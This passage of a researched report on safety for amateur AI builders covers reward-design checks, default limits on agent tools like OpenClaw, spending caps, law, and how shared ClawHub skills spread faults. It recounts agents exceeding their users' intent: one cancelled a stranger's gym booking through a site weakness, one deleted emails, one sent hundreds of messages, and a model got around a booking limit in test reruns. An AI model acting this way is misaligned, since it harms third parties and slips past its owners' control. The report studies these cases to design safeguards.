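(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total reward added by potential-based shaping depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy gets the same extra amount and the best policy stays the best. Andrew Ng and colleagues published this result in 1999. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues proved that all the other policies also keep their order, as long as they have the same starting situations.

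To make this the default, a library would have to take two functions instead of one: a reward for what the user really wants, and Φ for the hints. It would also need the value of γ. The reward is usually defined in the Gymnasium task, while γ is set in the Stable-Baselines3 learning algorithm, so the two libraries would have to share γ.

The library would also have to set Φ to zero at the end of each run. Otherwise, a dog that reached the basket in ten steps would keep about 9 extra points (0.99¹⁰ × 10). It could earn nearly as much by falling down a staircase next to the basket, if the fall ended the run. None of this is difficult to program, but users may find it harder to separate what they want from what they think will help.

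In Hungry Thirsty, if the participant had rewarded each step without hunger and used the four numbers as Φ, an agent at the water would have received 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.003 a step instead of 0.3, and would have gained nothing by staying. If the participant had entered the four numbers as the real reward, shaping would have preserved the agent's preference for the water, because the guarantee protects the best policy under the written reward even when that policy is bad.

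### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot could also take the written reward less literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V measures how good the resulting behaviour is under the true reward in the designer's test situations. Here β stands for the designer's skill and is unrelated to the drift penalty. The robot infers which true rewards could explain the written one.

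In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The test map has no lava, so a penalty for lava would have made no difference there, and the robot can't infer whether the designer would want one. When it encounters lava on a new map, it plans for the worst of the plausible rewards and avoids the lava.

In simulations, robots that reasoned this way avoided lava more reliably than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no built-in way of recognising lava. They did worse if a program had first sorted everything they saw into dirt, grass or target. The same caution would also make a robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest the robot could ask the designer instead, but they tested the method only with simulated designers.

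The method could have helped the Hungry Thirsty participant whose rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners. Many other rewards would have produced the same behaviour there, including some that make a longer walk worthwhile. So when the food moved to the opposite corner, the agent would have had reason to doubt that it should stay at the water. But if a participant had tested only opposite corners and submitted the reward anyway, the method would have inferred that the participant wanted an agent that never eats. It assumes that a reward works reasonably well wherever its designer tested it, but about half of the participants' rewards failed somewhere.

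Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, found a case where inferring one true reward can't work. A supervisor wants a robot to press whichever of two switches leads to a safe state, but has the switches mixed up. No reward can both seem right to the supervisor and make the robot press the correct switch. They propose that the program instead infer what the user expects to happen and ask about it. An expectation might be that the robot never enters certain situations, or that it spends at least some of its time in others.

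Checking the expectation "the agent will spend some time at the food" would have exposed the drinking agent immediately. But people don't always state their expectations correctly, as Rani and colleagues found when they asked for goals.

### One reward for each situation

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same idea to make rewards easier to write. A designer who writes one reward for several test situations may fix the behaviour in one and break it in another. In the paper's method, independent reward design, the designer writes a separate reward for each situation, and the program looks for a common reward that explains them all.

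Two studies tested this with people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Thirty people set rewards for a robot crossing five grid maps, and 60 set them for a robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone used both methods, adjusting the numbers with sliders. On average across the studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and scored 84.6% higher for ease of use. It also led to 69.8% less regret on new maps or rooms, meaning that the robots' behaviour came closer to the best possible.

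Three follow-up experiments, each with 80 people, found smaller benefits of 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With only two kinds, the task was easy with either method, and with all five, both methods required people to think about everything at once. The time saved was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

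These people weren't specialists, which makes the results encouraging for amateurs. But Ratner and colleagues showed them the route the robot should take, and a hobbyist normally has to work that out. The method also has to calculate the best behaviour for many candidate rewards, which is practical on a small grid but could be very slow for a robot that takes hours to train.

The method isn't a good fit for Hungry Thirsty, because all four combinations of hunger and thirst can occur in every layout. Its main benefit there would have been to make each participant look at the opposite-corner layout, which a tool could do without combining any rewards.

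### Comparing the reward's ranking with the user's

Muslimani and colleagues proposed a cheaper check in 2025, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The user compares pairs of example behaviours and picks the better one in each. The program adds up the reward for the same behaviours and counts how often the two rankings agree:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the user agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts those tied only for the user. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Computing it doesn't require knowing the true reward or training a new agent each time the reward changes.

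The participant's numbers from Hungry Thirsty show how it works. The table gives approximate totals over 200 steps, using the simplified round trip.

| Behaviour | User's ranking | Total, food 9 steps away | Total, food 3 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks between food and water | Best | 26 | 99 |
| Stays at the water | Middle | 60 | 60 |
| Never eats or drinks | Worst | −187 | −187 |

When the food is 9 steps away, the rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is 0.33. When the food is 3 steps away, they agree on all three, so it is 1. The check would have caught the problem only if the examples included a layout with distant food.

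A correct reward can score below 1. For example, a reward of one point for each step without hunger gives the last two behaviours the same total of zero. If the user prefers one of them, the coefficient is 2 / √6, or about 0.82.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between finished reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. With it, their success rate at picking one that trained a good agent rose by 41%. Nine of the 11 preferred having it, and the task took less mental effort.

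Choosing a reward is easier than writing one, so a study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) had 11 practitioners set the eight numbers in the reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants watched 15 of them. All 11 participants could see the total reward for each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

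Agents trained with those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small. The reported spread among the five is possible only if one person's agents landed nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did. Both groups could have worked out the agreement by hand, so the benefit seems to come from having a single number to improve. The work was still slow, and people made an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

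Muslimani and colleagues therefore also developed a way to learn a reward directly from the comparisons. In tests on Lunar Lander and two simulated robots, it did at least as well as the standard method. They proved that an idealised version would learn the same reward even if some comparisons were wrong, provided that each was more likely to be right than wrong. The method would suit hobbyists who can recognise good behaviour but can't put numbers on it. Someone would still need to produce varied examples for them to compare. For Lunar Lander, the researchers produced these by training agents with different rewards.

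### Searching for odd behaviour

A tool can also train an agent and show the user what it does. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that pauses during training and shows the runs with the highest reward. The user marks any part that looks wrong and can add a reason, such as "too many turns". The program generates similar examples, trains a second network to recognise them, and uses that network to penalise the behaviour in the next round.

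In one test, an agent on a small grid earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for each step forward, but lost nothing for turning. Reaching a goal three steps away scored 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent did better by turning on the spot for ever. The system corrected this and two other flawed rewards, one for motorway driving and one for ordering stock. However, a program stood in for the user and marked every run that met a fixed rule, such as four turns in a row, whereas a person might get bored or overlook something.

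Most people would have noticed an agent in Hungry Thirsty that never left the water, but a tool that showed only the highest-scoring runs might not have shown it. Under the first participant's rewards, an agent with food nearby earns more than the stuck agent, so the top runs would all have come from the easy layouts, where the reward works. A better tool would show the highest-scoring run in each layout.

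The choice of layouts also matters, because random ones can miss the hard case. With three runs, a tool could guarantee that this case is included by placing the food as near as possible, as far as possible and somewhere in between. For a robot vacuum, it could vary the size of the room or the amount of furniture. It would still miss anything nobody thought to vary, such as whether there is a dog in the room.

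### Asking a language model

A hobbyist can also ask a language model to write or review the reward function. In a typical tool, the model writes the reward as code, the tool trains an agent with it, and the model revises the code based on the results. Muslimani and colleagues point out that most reward design tools, including those based on language models, need training runs that are too slow for a study in which people wait for feedback. This makes it hard to find out whether the tools help amateurs write better rewards.

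Like the weak graders in the medical experiment, a model that reviews reward functions could approve some that a stronger judge would reject, and a hobbyist might trust its approval more than their own doubts.

The result probably also depends on what the model is asked. If someone described Hungry Thirsty and its aim, a good model might well suggest one point for each step without hunger. If they instead asked it to turn their ranking of the four situations into numbers, it could easily repeat the participants' mistake, since the ranking doesn't include how far away the food is.

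### A measure kept out of training

The simplest check is a second measure that the system isn't trained on. In Hungry Thirsty, this could be the number of steps without hunger. An agent that stayed at the water would have scored zero, however high its reward. The measure would have caught this failure in any layout where someone trained an agent, but not in the others.

TRL already lets a reward function record an extra number, which it plots alongside the reward without using it for training. Someone building the email assistant could have a second model judge whether each reply answers the customer's question, and stop training when that score begins to fall. This can matter because a flawed score can keep rising after real performance peaks, as happened around step 100 with the coding model that Beigi and colleagues trained.

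TRL's evaluation normally uses the same reward functions as training, but on new prompts. It can therefore reveal a model that has memorised its training questions, but not a fault in the reward functions themselves. If the grader gives points to empty replies in training, it will also do so in the evaluation.

A second measure also becomes less independent the more often someone relies on it. A hobbyist who trains twenty models and keeps the one with the best second score is optimising that score by hand, and may choose a model that exploits its flaws. Reading some of the answers helps, and TRL could make this easier by printing a few by default during training, which would take almost no extra effort. Someone who read ten of the email assistant's replies would probably notice that none of them mentioned whether Ana was getting a new kettle.

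## Which limits on action could tools ship by default, and who could require them?

A limit on action restricts what a system can do, whatever its objective is. If a robot vacuum can't leave the kitchen, a bad reward function may still teach it to tip out its own dust, but it can't fall down the stairs in the hall. Somebody has to think of the stairs before setting this limit, but "stay in the kitchen" is far easier to write than a complete reward for good cleaning, and it still works after the owner changes the reward.

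People who don't expect trouble rarely look for safety settings, so the limits that matter most for amateurs are the ones already on when they first start a tool.

### What OpenClaw permits from the start

OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* describes four levels of access to files and commands:

| Mode | Files | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Can read one folder | None |
| Guarded | Can read and change one folder | A person approves any that aren't on a list |
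| Workspace | Can read and change one folder | A language model allows them, refuses them or asks a person |
| Full | No restriction | No approval |

A user who keeps the default settings gets full access. OpenClaw can run commands in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, but this is also off by default. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains these defaults by describing the program as "a personal assistant for one trusted operator". Elsewhere, OpenClaw calls running commands without approval "intentional UX" (user experience) and not a vulnerability by itself.

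The defaults are stricter towards strangers. The program that controls the agents accepts connections only from the user's own machine, and it refuses wider access until the user sets up a way to log in. This is sensible protection against intruders, but it doesn't prevent a bad objective from a trusted operator, and Bird and Yue were both authorized to instruct their agents.

By default, one editing tool can change files only in the agent's own folder, but an agent with full access can change other files by running a command. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, an agent that can send messages can send them to any conversation on any connected service, so a request typed into a web chat can lead it to post on Discord. An agent with full access can also make permitted changes to OpenClaw's settings without asking.

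For programming, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends a more cautious setting than the default. An automatic reviewer examines any command that isn't on an approved list and passes the doubtful ones to a person. The user has to type a command to turn this setting on.

Other companies sell or give away stricter versions. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, an add-on that puts OpenClaw in a sandbox and lets it reach only a short list of internet addresses, including GitHub and Telegram, unless the user approves others. However, people who know about NemoClaw are probably already worried about what an agent might do.

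### Approval, separate accounts and undo

User approval is most useful for actions that are hard to reverse or that affect other people, but few tools sort actions this way. OpenClaw's guarded mode checks which program the agent wants to run. If the user has already approved curl, a common program for sending requests to websites, the agent could probably use it both to look up class times and to cancel a booking without asking again. A default based on consequences would let the agent read and draft freely but make it ask before sending, deleting, paying or cancelling. This is harder to build because the tool has to recognise a cancellation even on an unfamiliar website.

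A separate account with few rights avoids that difficulty. Gmail lets a program request permission to read mail without permission to delete it. If an agent's email tool requested only this by default, Yue's agent could have suggested deletions but not made them. A $50 prepaid card would likewise have capped what Béchard's agent could spend on phone software. OpenClaw agents often work through the user's own accounts, so a website can't distinguish them from the user.

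Users can't rely on agent software alone to undo an agent's actions. OpenClaw lets users change an agent's permissions during a task, and for many agents the new level applies from the next action. Someone in Yue's position could now switch the agent to read-only from the chat window. But this doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done, and users can't change permissions during some kinds of task.

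Online services often provide better protection. Gmail keeps deleted messages in a bin for 30 days and holds outgoing messages for five seconds by default so that the sender can cancel them. An agent tool could hold its outgoing messages for ten minutes. The delay would hardly matter for a morning news summary, but it would annoy anyone waiting for a quick reply.

### How fast and how often

A rate limit reduces harm by giving someone time to notice. If a tool allows at most *r* actions an hour and the user notices after *T* hours, the number of unwanted actions can't exceed

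N = r × T

Boyd's agent sent more than 500 messages in all. With a limit of 20 messages an hour, it could have sent at most 40 in two hours.

No-code services have a few default limits on action. If 100 or more new items trigger a Zapier workflow at once, Zapier normally holds the runs until the user decides what to do with them. In n8n, the AI Agent step stops after ten rounds unless the builder changes the number, but a workflow on the builder's own server has no overall time limit by default. Home Assistant won't start an automation again while its previous run is still going. Zapier and n8n also offer steps that wait for a person's approval, but the builder has to add them.

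Rate limits can stop fast loops but miss slow ones. The two Amazon sellers' rules changed each price only once a day, which is below any reasonable rate limit. A limit on the total change would have worked better. The book's price rose by a factor of 1.268 each day, so it more than doubled in three days (1.268³ ≈ 2.04), and a rule that paused repricing whenever a price had doubled would have stopped the climb then. Pricing software could ship with such a rule, although a seller of rare books might have to switch it off.

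### Hard spending caps

A consumer agent can cost its owner a lot in model fees alone, because it may keep sending requests all night. Willison (2026) argued that any service that charges by use should cut customers off at a fixed sum by default, and let them remove the limit by ticking a box that states the risk. An email alert isn't enough, since the customer may be asleep when it arrives.

In *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, Baker (2026) counted five new spending controls from AI and cloud companies between June 18 and August 26. Three were for the business plans ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise. The control most relevant to hobbyists is the one OpenAI restored on July 22 for its API, the paid service that lets programs use its models.

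OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that the limit a customer enters doesn't stop requests unless the customer turns on "Enforce a hard limit". OpenAI also assigns each account a monthly limit based on its payment history, which does stop requests. OpenAI had offered hard limits before. In a forum thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer reported that OpenAI's support staff said limits on individual projects had become notifications only, and that the documentation was wrong.

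Google has a stronger default, which limits new paying customers of its Gemini API to $250 a month, according to its *Billing*. New customers also normally pay in advance, starting at $10, and the service stops when the money runs out. A hobbyist who keeps these settings can therefore lose little more than the sum they put in. However, Google recommends automatic top-ups to avoid interruptions, and these remove most of that protection unless the customer also limits them.

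The $250 cap also rises automatically to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 in total and three days have passed since the first payment. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* presents this as a benefit, and for a growing business it is. If automatic top-ups are on, a runaway agent's spending could help its owner qualify for the higher cap.

Both companies warn of small overruns. Google's billing data can arrive about ten minutes late, so an agent that spends $2 a minute could go $20 over a project's limit before the service stops. In September, AWS announced monthly limits that pause a project, but Willison found that only some customers could use them so far.

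All these caps apply only to the company's own fees. A $10 limit on model use won't stop an agent with a saved credit card from buying a $900 phone subscription.

### Force, speed and area for robots

For robots, the most reliable limits sit between the learned policy and the motors. *Joint Safety Limits Explained*, a guide for robot programmers, gives an example of a joint whose motor can't push with more than 30 newtons. If a controller asks for 50, the software passes on 30. A speed limit works by reducing the permitted force as the joint gets faster:

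largest permitted force = k × (speed limit − current speed)

Suppose the speed limit is 1 metre per second and k is 100. At 0.5 metres per second the formula permits 50 newtons, so the fixed limit of 30 applies. At 0.9 metres per second the formula permits only 10. At 1.1 the result is −10, so the motor has to brake. A policy can't get round this by learning a better strategy, because it never controls the motor directly.

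LeRobot, the Hugging Face library for cheap robot arms, can limit how far a motor's target is from its present position. An early version of the code, *Add safety limits on relative action target*, describes the limit as optional and leaves it unset for the inexpensive Koch arm. It is also unset by default for the SO-101, a popular newer arm. For the larger Aloha arms, LeRobot set a default of 5 degrees per command and invited users to raise or remove it once they felt more confident.

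At 30 commands a second, a limit of 5 degrees per command still permits up to 150 degrees of movement in a second. That prevents a sudden lunge, but the arm could still knock over a glass of water. The limit also slows the control loop, because the program has to read each motor's position before it sends a command. This may be one reason the small arms don't use it. Their weak motors also make it less necessary.

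The free robotics library PlaCo can keep a robot's joints within their permitted range, but users have to enable this check, according to PlaCo's *Joint, velocity and torque limits*. The robot's description file already contains the permitted ranges, so a beginner probably has little reason to want the check off.

For a robot on wheels, halving the top speed removes three-quarters of the energy of a collision, because energy depends on the square of speed:

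½ × 3 kg × (0.8 m/s)² = 0.96 joules
½ × 3 kg × (0.4 m/s)² = 0.24 joules

Limits on area can be even simpler. If a hobbyist shuts the door during training, no policy can get the robot out of the room unless the robot has an arm and learns to open the door.

### Which limits would have saved the gym booking?

The cancelled booking in Melbourne is a hard test for default limits, because the agent did the harm with a single request that cost almost nothing.

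| Limit | Would it have prevented the cancellation? |
|---|---|
| The gym's system checks who owns a booking | Yes |
| The agent runs in a sandbox without internet access | Yes, but it couldn't have booked a class either |
| The user approves each new website | No, because Bird wanted the agent to use this one |
| The user approves unfamiliar commands | Only if a prompt appeared and Bird understood it |
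| The user approves any change to another person's booking | Yes, if the tool recognised it and Bird refused |
| Undo | No |
| Rate limit or spending cap | No |

OpenClaw's sandbox has no internet access by default, so Bird would have had to enable it before the agent could do anything useful. NVIDIA's list of permitted sites would have prompted Bird once, to approve contact with the gym. Bird would presumably have agreed, and that permission would have covered both booking a place and cancelling someone else's. An undo feature would not have helped, because the agent couldn't restore the other member's place.

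The best protection was therefore a check on the gym's side. A few lines of code would have stopped Bird's agent, any other agent, and any technically skilled member with a grudge. The AI Incident Database names Anthropic and Steinberger as developers and Bird as the deployer, but lists the booking software only among the systems involved.

Relying on websites alone would be optimistic, because many have faults like this one that their owners don't know about. An approval step for changes to other people's property is the only limit on the agent's side that would have worked and still allowed the booking, and OpenClaw doesn't ship it by default.

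### Do defaults change what happens?

The best evidence on defaults comes from outside AI. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among similar employees who had to sign up themselves. Most of the new participants also kept the low contribution rate the company had set. People could likewise keep a weak default limit on an AI tool if they take a $250 cap as a sensible amount to risk.

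A closer comparison is Microsoft's decision to block macros (small programs inside Office documents) by default in files from the internet. The security company Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022. Much of the fall came before the change reached most users, so attackers seem to have responded to the announcement. They also switched to other file types. An AI agent with a bad objective might similarly switch to another route if a limit leaves one open.

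The history of MongoDB, a free database program, is less encouraging. Early versions accepted connections from any address and required no password unless the user set one up. In July 2015 John Matherly, the founder of Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, found nearly 30,000 open MongoDB databases. The main Linux packages had by then switched to accepting only local connections, yet Matherly counted about 35,000 in December. Many ran newer versions, so either the owners or whoever prepared the copies they installed had changed the safer default. In early 2017 attackers wiped tens of thousands of open databases and left ransom notes.

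People needed to reach their databases from another computer, and removing the limit altogether was easier than adding a password. Users will probably keep a safe default longer if they can loosen it a little without switching it off.

Folders on Amazon's S3 cloud storage service were always private by default, but a wrong setting could open them to everyone, and many companies leaked data this way. Since April 2023, Amazon has blocked public access to all new folders by default, so an owner who wants to publish one has to remove that block in addition to changing the folder's own settings. The change makes accidents less likely, but it did nothing for folders that were already open.

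No comparable experiment exists for consumer agents, but one wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give half of a group of new users OpenClaw's full access and the other half guarded mode, then count the unwanted actions in each group and the people who switched guarded mode off.

### A default that DJI withdrew

The drone maker DJI shipped a hard limit for over a decade and then removed it. From 2013, its drones used satellite positioning to stay out of restricted areas such as those around airports and prisons. DJI (2025) announced that from January 13, its apps in the United States would show official aviation data and replace the no-fly zones with warnings. It had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier.

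DJI defended the decision in a second statement. It argued that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and had never required this kind of limit. They had instead chosen measures such as Remote ID, which has drones broadcast their identity. DJI's map also didn't always match the official one. Pilots who had official permission still had to apply to DJI and wait for a person to unlock the drone, which could delay rescue services. DJI added that the change in Europe had brought "no evidence of increased risk", but it published no figures.

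The complaint about delays is convincing, but DJI could have addressed it by unlocking drones faster. The argument about responsibility is weaker. Pilots who don't know about a restricted zone are responsible for entering it whether or not the drone has a limit, but the limit stopped them from flying there. Brendan Schulman, who once led DJI's policy work, warned that the change could matter most for pilots who know least about airspace.

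Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reports that operators of drones under 250 grams can switch Remote ID off, which leaves the warning as the main safeguard. The week before, a drone of this size had damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The limit was still in effect then, so its removal didn't cause the collision, and the old system didn't stop every dangerous flight.

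### Unread prompts, lost usefulness and editable code

People who see too many permission prompts stop reading them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission requests. In the rerun that TechRepublic described, the agent cancelled a stranger's booking in 20% of conversations. If Bird had approved cancellations at the same rate as Claude Code users, a prompt would have lowered that only to 18.6%. This estimate is pessimistic because most of Claude Code's requests are harmless and deserve approval, so the 93% figure doesn't show how often people approve something they would regret.

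The design of a prompt also matters. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million browser security warnings. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate but only 33% of Firefox's. The browsers had different users and Firefox required more clicks, so wording alone doesn't explain the gap, but the results do show that people don't ignore every warning. One prompt that reads "Cancel another member's booking?" would probably get more attention than twenty that show lines of code.

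When an agent with restricted access asks to change OpenClaw's setup from a messaging app, OpenClaw sensibly requires the user to approve the change by pressing a button or typing a command that names the request. A plain "yes" in the chat doesn't count, so an answer to a different question can't authorise the change by accident.

Tools can also reduce permission prompts by having a second model answer most of them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. By Anthropic's own measurement, an early version let through 17% of a set of real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. That is far from safe, but it may well be safer than relying on a user who approves nearly everything.

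Limits also make an agent less useful. Durnas's *Why Trying to Secure OpenClaw is Ridiculous* dismisses a fully restricted OpenClaw as ChatGPT "with extra steps". But limits can also reduce interruptions. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that Claude Code can run commands inside boundaries set in advance without asking about each one, which reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. This approach works well for programming, where most of the job happens in one folder. It helps much less with errands, because a gym booking, for example, has to reach the gym.

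Anyone can remove a limit from open code, and determined users will, including thieves like the one who turned Nexto into a cheating tool. Defaults are for the much larger number of people who would leave a limit in place. A limit that has to hold even against the owner must be somewhere the owner can't edit. Bird could have rewritten all of OpenClaw, but he couldn't have changed the gym's server, the limit on a prepaid card or Google's monthly cap.

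### What the law asks of amateurs and toolmakers

Most hobbyists fall outside the EU AI Act's duties for people who use AI systems, which don't apply to an individual's purely personal, non-professional activity. That exemption would cover someone booking a gym class. An accountant who automates the office's invoices isn't exempt, but the heavier duties concern high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can step in and stop them, which is close to a mandatory guardrail. A general assistant doesn't fall under that rule just because it can do harm.

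The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under its transparency rules. One of those rules requires providers to design their systems so that people know when they are talking to an AI. OpenClaw could therefore have some duty to make its agents identify themselves, but no duty to make them ask before cancelling a booking.

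The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. If defective software injures someone, damages their property or destroys their private data, they can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity, so a non-profit foundation that gives its program away will usually be exempt. A company that sold small computers with OpenClaw already installed would be liable for the whole product, including the free software, and would therefore have a good reason to ship it with stricter settings.

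The gym member who lost a place on the waitlist couldn't claim under these rules even if OpenClaw were a commercial product, because they don't cover that kind of damage. They could cover destroyed private emails. The rules also don't apply to a hobbyist who builds a robot for private use, though a neighbour whose window the robot breaks can still sue under ordinary negligence law.

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU law that comes closest to requiring safe defaults. From December 2027, companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU must normally ship them in a "secure by default configuration". The Act exempts free software that nobody makes money from, and it places lighter duties on foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use. Because the Act is about security, it could cover a database left open to the internet, but it probably doesn't cover an agent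 that does something harmful with access its owner gave it.

American laws on advanced AI target a different group. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are aimed at developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A gaming graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need

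10²⁶ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹² seconds

or about 32,000 years to reach the threshold. A hobbyist who adds a little training to somebody else's huge model doesn't become a frontier developer in California, because the law looks at the computing power each developer used. SB 53's safety duties also concern catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. The companies behind the models in hobbyists' agents do fall under these laws, but a cancelled pilates booking doesn't.

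Lawmakers can require defaults for consumer goods. Since April 2024, British law has banned the sale of connected devices that share one default password. EU rules for the two lightest classes of consumer drone set a top speed of 19 metres per second and a height limit of 120 metres.

The drone rules also cover people who build their own. A home-built drone doesn't need a manufacturer's certificate, but if it weighs 250 grams or more, its owner normally has to fly it well away from people and at least 150 metres from residential areas. The law limits where the drone can fly rather than inspecting the builder's code. An equivalent rule for consumer agents would require the services they act through to make checks, such as confirming who owns a booking before cancelling it.

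Companies could act sooner than lawmakers. Many OpenClaw users pay for a commercial model, so a model vendor could offer lower prices or higher usage limits to tools that require the user's approval before deleting or paying. Card issuers could offer cards with a low spending limit for agents, as they already do for teenagers. These measures wouldn't affect someone who runs an open model at home with approval turned off. Companies can also withdraw voluntary limits at any time, as DJI did.

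## How could the harm grow?

Most of the known amateur mistakes wasted a little time or money. Small harms can still add up if enough people run systems that cause them, and a single mistake can do a lot of damage if thousands of systems share it.

### A formula for scattered harm

The expected harm in a year is roughly

H = N × T × p × s

N is the number of systems in use, T is the number of tasks each one does, p is the rate of harmful side effects per task, and s is their average severity. Suppose people run a million consumer agents, each agent does 300 tasks a year, and one task in 100,000 harms somebody. With these invented numbers, the agents cause

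1,000,000 × 300 × 1/100,000 = 3,000

harmful side effects a year. If each one costs its victim $50, the total is $150,000, or 15 cents per agent.

Hardly any owner would notice a problem. An agent that does 300 tasks a year causes one harmful side effect every 333 years on average, so 99.7% of owners get through a given year without one and could honestly tell their friends that the agent is safe.

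The formula uses averages, so it understates the harm if the agents that do the most tasks also have the most access.

### When thousands of agents share a fault

Independent errors are spread fairly evenly over time. If they average 3,000 a year, the total will fall between about 2,890 and 3,110 in 19 years out of 20. Gyms, shops and card companies would together have to sort out roughly eight cases a day.

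Suppose that a template, an add-on or a model has a fault that affects 2% of the agents, or 20,000 of them. If each causes one harmful side effect before anyone fixes the fault, they do as much damage at once as independent errors do in nearly seven years. Even if such a fault had only a 15% chance of occurring in any year, it would add as many harmful side effects on average as all the independent errors (0.15 × 20,000 = 3,000). A gym can phone one member to restore a lost booking, but it can't easily do this for hundreds on the same morning.

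Shared faults are at least easier to find. Twenty thousand complaints attract attention, and one correction can work for everybody who installs it.

### Copied add-ons

OpenClaw users share add-ons, called *skills*, on a public site called ClawHub. A skill is mainly a text file of instructions, which the agent follows using whatever access its owner has given it. Xiong and Zhang counted 65,175 skills there in June, almost twice as many as in March (*After the Party*, 2026). The most popular tenth accounted for 47% of all downloads.

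Few people seem to review these skills. Almost 78% had no stars or comments. Of the skills Xiong and Zhang could read, 85% showed signs of using files, commands, the internet or something else that could do damage. That count is broad, because a web address in the text was enough to qualify.

ClawHub also runs three automatic scanners, which disagreed about 38% of the skills that all three had checked. Two people with software security experience judged 180 skills, without seeing the scanners' results, to find out which scanner was right. By their standard, the best scanner caught 61% of the skills that needed a closer look and the worst caught 22%. Xiong and Zhang drew the 180 from a pool of only 276, so the rates may differ for the whole site.

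Most reports about bad skills concern deliberate attacks. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reported that the security company Koi had found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. An academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, identified only 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, perhaps because it used different criteria. ClawHub then began scanning new skills, but Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked.

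Careless skills are closer to amateur reward design, because their authors mean well. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, described many skills with faults such as excessive permissions or passwords left in the text, and linked them to people who generate code quickly and publish it immediately. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. A vulnerability does harm only if something triggers it, so the share of skills that have hurt anyone may be much lower.

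Copying makes a faulty skill hard to remove. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 137,470 skills for various agents and found that two-thirds had at least one near-copy. In 95% of the matching pairs, the skills had different authors. One skill for security testers had 22 near-copies, eight of which also contained code for taking remote control of a computer. Removing only the first skill would have left those eight online.

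Faults seem to spread less than text does. Zhu and colleagues followed 16,587 links from 938 skills with potentially dangerous code, and only 16% led to a skill with the same kind of code. Similar text also doesn't prove copying, since two people may describe the same task in similar ways.

There is no well-documented case of an honest mistake in one skill harming thousands of people at once. With 65,000 skills available, most probably have too few users to affect 2% of agents. The parts that everybody shares are a bigger concern. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) notes that OpenClaw has no versioned contracts (guarantees about which functions will keep working) with its skills. An update to OpenClaw could therefore break many skills on the same day.

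A fault in a model may spread even further, because it can affect people who have never copied files from each other but whose agents use the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 got around the booking limit in nearly all of Aikido's test conversations, so anyone who gave that model a similar request could have had much the same experience as Bird.

### Stronger models, same instructions

A harmless omission can become harmful when the model is stronger, as happened with the larger networks in Pan and colleagues' simulations. A model that couldn't find the weakness in the Melbourne gym's software would have told Bird that the class was full.

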